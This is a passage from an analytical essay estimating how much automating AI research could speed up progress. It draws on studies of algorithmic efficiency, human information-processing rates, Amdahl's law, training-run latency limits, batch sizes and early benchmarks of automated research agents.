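MIRI's figure is also for catch-up progress, meaning how little compute developers need to match a level that someone else has already reached. They can do this by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, discusses an early example, DistilBERT, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation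 reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself show how to build a more capable model with the same compute as the teacher.

The apparent importance of better algorithms also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that they look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. When the target is hard, they seem to explain almost all the progress, because early models might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

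All the estimates are based on little data. In the six-times estimate, k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in k change the result a lot. Using only the Llama 2 models gives four times a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives twenty. Estimates from trend lines through record-setting models can be much further off. Ho notes in the review that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or more than 200 million times a year.

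Ho also reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the method in Ho's 2024 work treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time. Correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is still about ten times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he suggests that he holds this estimate loosely.

Improvement of ten times a year would compound to a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks much of it came from data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, material from paid experts and examples written by other models. These improvements are real, but they are weak evidence about whether better learning algorithms remain to be found.

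In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Byrnes tries to separate the sources of progress. His test case is nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 seven years earlier, about 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and engineering for particular chips for 2.5. Excluding hardware, the gain would be a hundredfold in seven years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

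These factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. He estimates that core learning algorithms have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and one correction to how developers sized their models. He takes this as support for the view that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. He makes an exception for changes of paradigm. That exception is large here, because a search for learned learning algorithms might find such a change.

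### Gains that came with scale

To test past innovations, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the LSTM, they reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. This left most of the supposed 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

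The likely explanation is that some gains grow with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023 suggests that the switch to an early Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The sizing correction, which was to use smaller models and more data for a given amount of compute, contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations only 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to a factor of about 3,360 since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 per year, and the first two account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

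Two discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips may therefore account for much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries. The rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models, all with the same modern design, whose efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but does not rise relative to an ordinary Transformer.

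*Algorithmic progress in language models* considered this kind of effect but left it out of its main model because its fits suggested that the effect was negligible. The new experiments give good reason to doubt that choice, but they don't settle the matter, because the largest Transformer had 29 million weights and the LSTM results reach 2023 only by extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

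If the result holds, an automated laboratory could find excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising A to 100,000 adds nothing, because the minimum is now T. If the laboratory then doubles its training compute, raising T to 200, capability rises to 40,000.

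The same appendix mentions a more hopeful interpretation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing, which made those algorithms the ones worth looking for. A laboratory with fixed compute might look for different algorithms. The historical record can't show how many it would find, because training compute grew throughout the period.

### The distance to physical limits

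In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to estimate how much software could ultimately improve, rather than extrapolating from past gains. Their estimate, in what they call a rough research note, is about 13 orders of magnitude.

They estimate that the human brain performs 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. In February 2025, they assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 operations. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than the brain, so learning efficiency could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

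They place the limit beyond the human brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of their learning material is poor. The brain also has to satisfy biological constraints, and it evolved through blind search. Davidson estimates that improving on all this would add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, which brings their total to 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The estimate for chips has a firmer basis than the one for software. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and from this Davidson and colleagues calculate that conventional computing could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient. No known law gives a corresponding figure for learning, so the software estimate depends on one comparison with an animal and a judgement of how much better a machine could be. The comparison is loose, because a large language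 model learns from far more text than anyone could read and ends up with different abilities.

Even so, a gap of five orders of magnitude would be strong evidence that current methods are not near the best. If methods improved tenfold each year, closing the gap would take five years; at 2.1 times a year, it would take more than fifteen. Closing the full 13 orders of magnitude would take 13 years at the faster rate and about 40 at the slower one. These times assume a constant rate of progress, but later improvements may be harder to find.

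The 10^24 operations also don't include the evolutionary search that produced the brain's way of learning, so the brain is better evidence that efficient learning is possible than that a laboratory could discover it.

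## How fast a person can specify and judge experiments

Krueger's case for a very large speed-up depends on people being slow at entering experiments, however many improvements are left to find. Researchers have measured how fast people type, read and make simple decisions, so part of this claim is easy to check.

### Typing, reading and ten bits per second

Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, asked 168,960 volunteers to copy fifteen English sentences each. The volunteers averaged 52 words a minute, counting every five characters as a word. The fastest tenth typed more than about 78 words a minute, and the slowest tenth fewer than about 26. The volunteers came from a website that offers typing tests and courses, so they may not be typical. Copying is also easier than composing, so a researcher probably takes longer to write an experiment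 from scratch than to copy it.

People can read ordinary prose about five times as fast as they can type it. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about ten bits of information per second, almost regardless of the task. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, which gives ten bits per second. (Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.) By the same calculation, the average volunteer in the typing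 study produced about four bits per second.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor memorizes a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record-holder spent 5.5 seconds studying a cube that could have been in any of about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Professional StarCraft players have a similar rate, ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that a brain implant would let a person communicate with a computer no faster than a telephone does.

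The estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Specifying an experiment is a conscious task, so his objection matters little here.

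A bigger problem is that the number of bits depends on how well someone can predict the message. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, measured how many bits language models need to encode English audiobooks. A small model needed about 28 bits per second of speech, and a much larger one about 25. Earlier studies of speech found 39 and 50, while Zheng and Meister's method gives 13 for a presentation at a comfortable pace. Kamper's figures also describe the words and sounds of speech, which may carry more or less information than the message the speaker has in mind. Zheng and Meister's own table of tasks runs from about 5 to 50 bits per second. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure, but it is precise enough for an argument about differences of many orders of magnitude.

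### Writing one experiment three ways

Suppose an experiment takes 1,000 characters to specify, including some changed code and the settings for the run. A person typing at average speed needs almost four minutes. A language model needs two and a half seconds if it outputs 100 tokens per second, where a token is a piece of text about four characters long. Real speeds vary widely with the model and the hardware. A search program that picks random values for a list of settings needs less than a millisecond, rounded up to one millisecond in the table.

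| Who or what writes the specification | Writing time | Writing time plus a five-minute run |
|---|---|---|
| Average typist | 3 min 53 s | 8 min 53 s |
| Typist at 120 words a minute | 1 min 40 s | 6 min 40 s |
| Language model at 100 tokens per second | 2.5 s | 5 min 2.5 s |
| Search program | 0.001 s | 5 min |

The language model writes about 90 times as fast as the average typist, and the search program more than 200,000 times as fast, which are the kind of speedups Krueger had in mind. But even when a run takes only five minutes, replacing the typist with either one saves less than half the total time.

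The comparison also overstates the machines' speed advantage. The search program only fills in blanks in a template that a person wrote. If the template has ten settings with ten options each, a complete set of choices contains 33 bits, which a person could convey in about three seconds at ten bits per second. Current language models often reason at length before they answer, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add 50 seconds. If a person then read the result before starting the run, that would add about 43 seconds at Brysbaert's rate. The whole process would take a little over a minute and a half, only about two and a half times as fast as typing the specification by hand.

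### One command, ten thousand runs

Researchers rarely type out each experiment. A 60-character command, which takes about 14 seconds to type, can specify a run for every combination of four settings with ten values each. That makes 10,000 runs, which would take one chip almost five weeks at five minutes a run.

The main objection to Krueger's example is that the scarce resource in 2021 was judgement about which runs were worth the chip time and what the results meant. Researchers could already start large searches with a single command. The 10,000 runs in the example are also variations on one idea, and somebody had to decide to vary those four settings.

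The objection is right about typing, but people also need time to judge, even when the decision is trivial. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that cognitive control, the process by which people select what to attend to, can handle about 3 to 4 bits per second. They based this on how accurately people responded to stimuli that varied in uncertainty and viewing time.

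The number of bits in a research decision, though, is a poor measure of how hard the decision is to make. Whether to spend a week of computing power on an idea is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit. At ten bits per second, a person could communicate that answer in a tenth of a second, but might need a month to reach it.

This partly rescues Krueger's argument, because a large loop speed-up requires long human turns. It also requires a machine that judges much faster than a person, and generating text quickly is no evidence of that. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that the limit on conscious thought is "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation". A comfortable speaking rate for a presentation is 160 words a minute, while a language model producing 100 tokens per second writes about 4,500 words a minute.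 If the model can reach an equally good conclusion in the same number of words, it will be about 28 times as fast.

A model can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a person with an ordinary job works about 40. Together, these advantages come to a factor of nearly 120. But if the model needs ten times as many words as the person to judge equally well, the factor drops to about 12. Running more copies would help with questions that can be split up, but less with a chain of decisions in which each depends on the last.

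### Waiting for a person

Results often wait before anyone starts thinking about them. A run that finishes at 5 p.m. on Friday waits 64 hours for a researcher who returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. There is little sign that working longer adds much to people's output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company as they adopted AI coding tools. The average developer's output roughly doubled, while active days rose only from 14.1 to 15.2 a month. The extra days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase in output.

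A person can think properly about only one experiment at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that people who face two tasks at once have to delay the second, and that even chess grandmasters consider moves one by one. Nobody knows why the brain has this limit. If ten experiments finish together and each needs half an hour of thought, the last one waits four and a half hours.

The number of experiments one person can follow therefore depends on how much thought each one gets. An agent that completed 12 experiments an hour around the clock, the ideal rate for Karpathy's project, would finish 2,016 a week. Someone who spent all 40 working hours on the results would have 71 seconds for each, enough to read about 280 words but not to think about them. In practice that person would look at a summary and a few promising runs, and would have to trust the person or program that had chosen them.

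Meetings and approvals can cause longer delays than typing or thinking. If a group approves new experiments once a week, the average wait after a result is three and a half days. Removing that wait would make the loop about a thousand times as fast for a five-minute run, but a five-minute run on one chip doesn't need a committee's approval. Companies have more reason to require approval for expensive runs, which tend to be long. For a week-long run, removing the wait would make the loop only one and a half times as fast.

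### Stating the aim and delegating the rest

In an intermediate case between research by hand and full automation, a person states the aim and AI agents write the code, start the runs and report back. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that this arrangement can bring large gains without an autonomous AI researcher. It suggests shortening the feedback loops of a company's existing researchers.

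Its list of tasks to hand over includes turning instructions into code, working out what the researcher meant, fixing small faults when a run fails to start, checking for bugs, and alerting someone when an experiment goes wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and it is comparatively easy to train a model to do them because a developer can generate many examples and score the results. Companies could also record their own researchers working at their computers and train models to imitate them.

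Good taste in research is harder to train because evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea. A model could learn from this evidence by reinforcement learning, but it too would have to wait for the experiments.

Suppose a researcher spends six hours of an eight-hour day writing code and watching runs, and two hours deciding what to do next. Agents that did the coding and monitoring instantly would cut her turn to a quarter of its length, even if they could not choose good research questions. This supports the essay's main argument, but its title goes too far, because the tasks AI does badly determine how much of the turn remains and therefore limit the acceleration.

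The essay contains no measurements, but the software company that He and colleagues studied gives some idea of what happens when code becomes easy to produce. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before the company adopts it. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

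It reached the target in the tenth month, but output rose much less than the use of AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The typical pull request also became larger, so this count somewhat understates the extra code. But part of the increase may have had other causes, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The estimate preferred by He and colleagues, which compares developers within the same month, is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

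### When review becomes the limit

The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, partly because more developers were contributing. The number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

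The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after the change. Reviewers handled the extra load mostly by approving twice as many pull requests without comment. The company's total number of commented reviews still rose by roughly two-thirds, mostly because it had more reviewers. He and colleagues conclude that "human attention and judgment" become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to adoption than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

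Less human review did not visibly harm the code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the old reviews had been unnecessary. But these measures miss defects nobody had noticed yet, and they don't show whether the code had become harder to maintain.

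Mistakes may be harder to catch in AI research than in ordinary software development. A faulty change to a product can break something customers use, and then someone will notice. But a wrong conclusion from a small experiment can go unnoticed until a large training run depends on it. Checking such a conclusion may also mean rerunning the experiment, which takes chips as well as attention.

Academic publishing has the same imbalance. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers. The software company had already moved partly in that direction late in the study, when it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. This shortened the wait for human reviewers on many of them.

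## How fast the loop runs once the person is out

Automatic approval removes one wait from the research loop. Once the person is removed entirely, only the agent's turn and the experiment take time. If H is the human's turn time, A is the agent's turn time and R is the run time, the loop speeds up by a factor of (H + R) ÷ (A + R).

### Two hours against one minute

Suppose a researcher needs two hours to digest a result and set up the next experiment, and an agent makes an equally good choice in one minute. In the middle column of the table, the researcher never stops working. In the last column, she works 40 hours a week and the agent works all 168.

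| Run time | Speed-up over a researcher who never stops | Speed-up over a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 118 | 496 |
| 5 minutes | 21 | 88 |
| 1 day | 1.08 | 1.75 |

With five-minute runs, the researcher completes about 19 loops in her working week, and the agent completes 1,680 in the same week. With day-long runs the gap is much smaller, because the chips keep running while she is at home. She completes four runs a week and the agent completes seven. If she works from nine to five, she can start runs at 11 a.m. on Monday, 1 p.m. on Tuesday, 3 p.m. on Wednesday and 5 p.m. on Thursday. The last one finishes as she leaves on Friday, so she doesn't see its result until Monday.

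If the agent also takes only one second for its turn, the loop with a one-second experiment runs about 3,600 times faster than with a person, or 15,000 times faster than with a person who works a 40-hour week. But one second is only enough for a search program to pick new settings, or for a language model to write about a hundred tokens. The comparison therefore holds only for choices that the agent can make in that second as well as a person could with two hours of thought.

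### Amdahl's law

The formula is a special case of Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to scientific progress. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Making 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, for example, makes the whole job only about 1.65 times as fast. In the research loop, f is the human turn's share of the time, H/(H + R), and S is H/A. Substituting these gives the loop speed-up again. With a five-minute run, the two-hour human turn takes up 96 percent of the loop and the agent is 120 times as fast, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.04 + 0.008), or about 21. An agent that needed no time would raise the speed-up only to 25.

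Removing a person whose turn takes two hours makes the loop a thousand times faster only if the agent's turn and the run take about seven seconds or less in total.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law but treats thinking as the slow part. If about 90 percent of scientific labour is routine and 10 percent is insight that has to come one step after another, the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold. The paper links this to an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. At that limit, a century of work would take ten years, and five years would require insight to take up only 5 percent of the work. The paper attributes the limit to the logical structure of discovery rather than to AI capability, which seems wrong. Logic fixes the order of the steps, so adding more agents doesn't speed up the insights, but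 an agent that thinks faster can still finish each step sooner.

Faster thinking does not shorten a run, though. One participant in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected "one massive binding constraint, which is human time" to disappear once models cross a certain threshold, which would leave only R in the formula.

Small meta-learning problems are the clearest case where both turns and runs are short. In a search with 10,000 outer steps, each with one ten-second training run, a researcher who spent two hours on every step would need nearly ten years of 40-hour weeks. A program would need 28 hours, making it about 3,000 times as fast. But researchers have never done these searches by hand. Programs were already running such outer loops in 2016, so this speed-up was part of the ordinary pace of research when Krueger wrote,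 and full automation can't add it again.

### The shortest possible training run

Even with unlimited chips, training a model takes a certain minimum time. The model learns from one batch of text at a time, and each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Within a step, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to calculate the gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, model each layer as two large matrix multiplications in each direction. Each multiplication has a minimum delay, or latency, for starting the calculation and passing results between chips. So

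minimum run time = 4 × layers × latency × (training tokens ÷ batch size)

The measured minimum time for one multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip is about 4.5 microseconds. Allowing for the network as well brings the assumed latency to 9 microseconds. At that latency, a model with 100 layers needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per training step. Training it on a trillion tokens in batches of four million takes 250,000 steps, or at least 15 minutes.

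Real runs of this kind take far longer because companies have too few chips to get near the minimum time. A multiplication on one chip typically takes between 1 and 10 milliseconds in a large training run, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider latency much too small to matter for current runs. By their formulas, a run of 10^26 operations, roughly the largest at the time, could finish in under five hours, but it would need millions of chips, and many would be idle most of the time.

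The floor matters more as models grow, since larger models need more training data and therefore more steps. Under the same assumptions, the largest run that can finish in a given time grows with the square of that time. The limit is about 2 × 10^31 operations in three months and about 2 × 10^29 in nine days, a tenth as long. Well below that limit, at about 2 × 10^28 operations for a three-month run, chips start to sit idle because they cannot move data quickly enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their latency limits could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. They think better hardware might cut latency tenfold, but probably not much further with technology similar to today's.

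### Why bigger batches stop helping

If each batch contained more text, the run would need fewer steps, and more chips could share each step. This works well up to a point. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights, and more text makes the estimate less noisy. Once it is accurate enough, extra text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from earlier work:

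progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies between samples of text. When the batch is as large as the noise scale, a step makes half the maximum progress. Making the batch four times as large raises this to 80 percent, so the step uses four times as much computation to make 1.6 times as much progress.

The batch size at which returns start to fall off like this is the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define it as the size at which training needs 20 percent more steps than it would if larger batches saved steps in exact proportion. They trained language models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical size depends mainly on the amount of training data, and hardly at all on the size of the model.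 *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula, in tokens:

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For a training run on a trillion tokens, the critical batch size is about 10 million tokens, so the run needs 100,000 steps. At 3.6 milliseconds each, these take at least six minutes. With ten times as much data, the critical batch size is only about three times as large, so the number of steps rises 3.4-fold. These figures come from extrapolating a formula from small models well beyond the data behind it.

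The formula may also be too strict. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compared batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in training runs on 10.4 billion tokens. After the learning rate was tuned for each batch size, the best loss varied by no more than 0.004. The researchers concluded that all the sizes were below the critical batch size, although the formula would put it at about 1.2 million tokens. They used a different training method and looked at the final loss instead of counting steps, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

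The latency limit depends heavily on how the critical size grows in very large runs. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main model, the critical size rises with the sixth root of training compute. If it instead rose with roughly the cube root, as DeepSeek reported for its own models, the limit for a three-month run could be as high as 3 × 10^36 operations. Such a run would use more energy than the world uses in a year, so latency would no longer be the practical limit.

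Reinforcement learning has a longer delay, because a language model must finish an attempt before anyone can score it. If each training step waits 50 seconds for new answers, a thousand steps take about 14 hours, however many chips are available. Developers can overlap some of the answer generation with training, but then the model learns partly from answers an older version wrote.

### Runs of three months or more

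The largest training runs can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If each loop contained such a run, replacing a two-hour human turn would speed it up by less than 0.1%. Laboratories instead try changes in smaller runs first, then combine many of them in the large one. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists, among the bottlenecks that benchmark results leave out, the long time it takes to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

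Epoch AI estimated in July 2025, from 38 models, that training runs for frontier language models had become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months don't make sense, because algorithms and chips improve so much in that time that a run started later can overtake them. It calculated that the trend would reach this limit around May 2027.

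If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a developer who wants the best model by a fixed date should start training 1/g before that date. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation for the money each year. Together these raise efficiency 4.05-fold a year, so g is 1.4 per year and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If algorithmic progress became ten times as fast and hardware progress stayed the same, the best length would fall to about one month. Automated research might therefore lead companies to choose shorter runs, even if today's are long.

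Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research group, describes how developers could shorten training runs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model in half the time, provided the work still spreads well across the chips. In exchange, the developer gives up the better model it could have trained in the original time. The resulting delay between generations of AI affects whether progress accelerates.

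### More experiments do not shorten a chain

Suppose answering a question takes a chain of 20 experiments. Each lasts a day and has three possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. With one machine, the chain takes 20 days. With a hundred machines, a laboratory can work on a hundred such chains at once. Its throughput, the number of results per day, rises from one to a hundred, but its latency, the time to finish a chain, is still 20 days.

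In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this the "serial depth" of experiments. He argues that more compute allows more streams of experiments at once, but that shortening each stream takes better technology, such as faster chips. He compares this to doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

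A laboratory can save some time by running experiments before it knows whether it will need them. With 13 machines, it can run the first experiment, the three that might follow it and the nine that might follow those on the same day. That covers three links of the chain, so all 20 take a week. Covering ten links a day takes 29,524 machines, and covering all 20 in one day takes about 1.7 billion. The laboratory would also have to know in advance which experiment each result would call for. An agent that can guess the likely result can skip most of the branches, but it has to go back if it guesses wrong.

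Extra machines can also test more ideas at each step. If the gains from different ideas follow a bell curve centred on zero, the best of 100 ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. Testing a hundred times as many ideas therefore makes each step only about one and a half times as large.

But removing the person changes the best way to use a fixed number of chips. Suppose ten experiments each take a day on a tenth of the chips. Run side by side, they finish in 24 hours, but none can build on the others. If training spreads efficiently over all the chips, each experiment takes 2.4 hours, and an agent with one-minute turns can run all ten in sequence in 24 hours and nine minutes, using every earlier result to choose the next experiment. A researcher with two-hour turns would need 42 hours, even without sleep. The loop formula leaves out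 this gain when it holds run time fixed at a level that suits people, who have had good reason to run slow experiments in parallel while they think.

Better choices of experiment also help, because they reduce the number of loops. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at designing experiments and learning from the results, and measures the value of this skill in serial compute. The researchers think its value in parallel compute, which matters more at the leading companies, is probably growing faster. They also say that the strongest entries so far came from tuning and moderately difficult adaptation and contained no novel ideas.

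Even with enough machines to run more agents, adding them may not help much, because agents may duplicate each other's work. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model train faster, for a fixed period and measuring how progress changes. He expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their logs directly. But he points out that hardly anyone has studied the limits.

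### Small models as stand-ins

Two participants in the interview study thought that AI systems would have little trouble producing ideas but more trouble telling good ones from bad. If judging an idea takes an experiment, the easiest way to save time is to make the experiment smaller. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a model with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data needs about a hundredth of the compute. On the same chips, a 90-day run shrinks to about 22 hours, and cutting both weights and data by another factor of ten reduces it to about 13 minutes. Researchers can train several small models of different sizes, see how the benefit of a change varies with size, and extrapolate to the large model.

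If each run takes 13 minutes, replacing a two-hour human turn with a one-minute automated one would make the loop about nine times as fast. Most of the potential speedup from automating research therefore comes from using small models. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolating from very small scales is already possible and that further research could plausibly improve it.

Extrapolating from small experiments can overstate or understate a method's value at scale. VeLO looked excellent on small models and failed on large ones, so small tests would have led a laboratory to adopt it. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, which shows that a laboratory running only tiny experiments could underestimate its most valuable discovery. Chan and colleagues leave open whether experiments must keep growing along with the largest training runs. If they must, each experiment will need more time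 or more chips, and the total compute budget becomes important.

Comparing even two small models fairly takes some care. A batch that suits a large run may be above the critical size for a small one, which would then do badly for reasons unrelated to the idea under test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* avoids this in runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens by calculating the critical size for each run, subtracting 20 percent and rounding down to the nearest power of two. At a billion tokens, the critical size is 389,000 tokens and the rule gives a batch of about 262,000. An agent that runs thousands of small experiments needs rules like this, or it may mistake the effects of batch size for the effects of its ideas.

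### Stopping early

Another way to save time is to end a run once it looks unpromising. If nine out of ten experiments have clearly failed a tenth of the way through, running ten in a row takes as long as 1.9 full runs, which is more than five times as fast as finishing all ten.

A model's loss partway through training is not always a good guide to its final loss. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss, so a run with a high learning rate can look worse than another run until then. The usual learning-rate schedules also require developers to set the length of the run in advance, so a long run stopped halfway is not equivalent to a complete run of half the length.

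Zhang and colleagues get around the fixed length by keeping the learning rate constant and evaluating a running average of the weights:

new average = τ × old average + (1 − τ) × current weights

Here τ is slightly below one, so the average changes slowly and smooths out the noise of individual steps. In their experiments, averaging matched the standard schedules without needing a planned end date, especially for large batches. It makes early results easier to compare, but it can't reveal an advantage that appears only later in training. An automated laboratory that relied on stopping early would therefore keep selecting ideas that show gains quickly.

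### Improving a model instead of retraining it

A laboratory can also keep improving the same model through post-training, without repeating the expensive first stage of training. Forethought lists better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways of running the model among the changes that take effect without retraining, and gives further training of an existing model as another possibility. When a change needs no training run, the loop can be as short as the test that scores the result, which might take minutes for a change to a prompt.

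Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training as a possible way round long training runs but say it is unclear how far this can go. They also note the lack of direct evidence on how much slow processes hold up AI progress. Repeated post-training is least useful for the discoveries that interested Krueger most. A new learning algorithm for the first stage of training has no effect on a model that has already completed that stage, and a new network design usually needs new weights. A laboratory can test either one on small models within hours, but it still has to train a new frontier model to use the discovery at that scale.

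## Trials of automated research loops

Several groups have let AI agents run the research loop on their own, nearly always with models small enough to train in minutes or hours. RE-Bench, published in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, was an early comparison of agents with people. Agents and human experts attempted the same seven machine learning engineering problems, each scored automatically.

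The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts narrowly overtook them, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents could try solutions very quickly but gained little from extra time, so judgement limited their progress. Newer models have done much better on problems with a clear score.

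### Making training code faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

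The factor of 52 depends on how wasteful the original code was. Code can become 50 times as fast if it wastes 98 percent of its time, but at most twice as fast if it wastes half. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models on identical code is more useful and shows a large improvement in under a year. But Anthropic gives only the person's working time and not Claude's, so the result can't be converted into a loop speed-up. Each test is presumably short with a model this small, so the slow part would be the agent's turn and its choice of changes.

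*Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested 16 newer agents on 32 tasks that required speeding up whole applications. The two best, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, made the program at least twice as fast on 22 or more tasks. Single runs were too noisy to rank most of the others.

### Seven hundred experiments in two days

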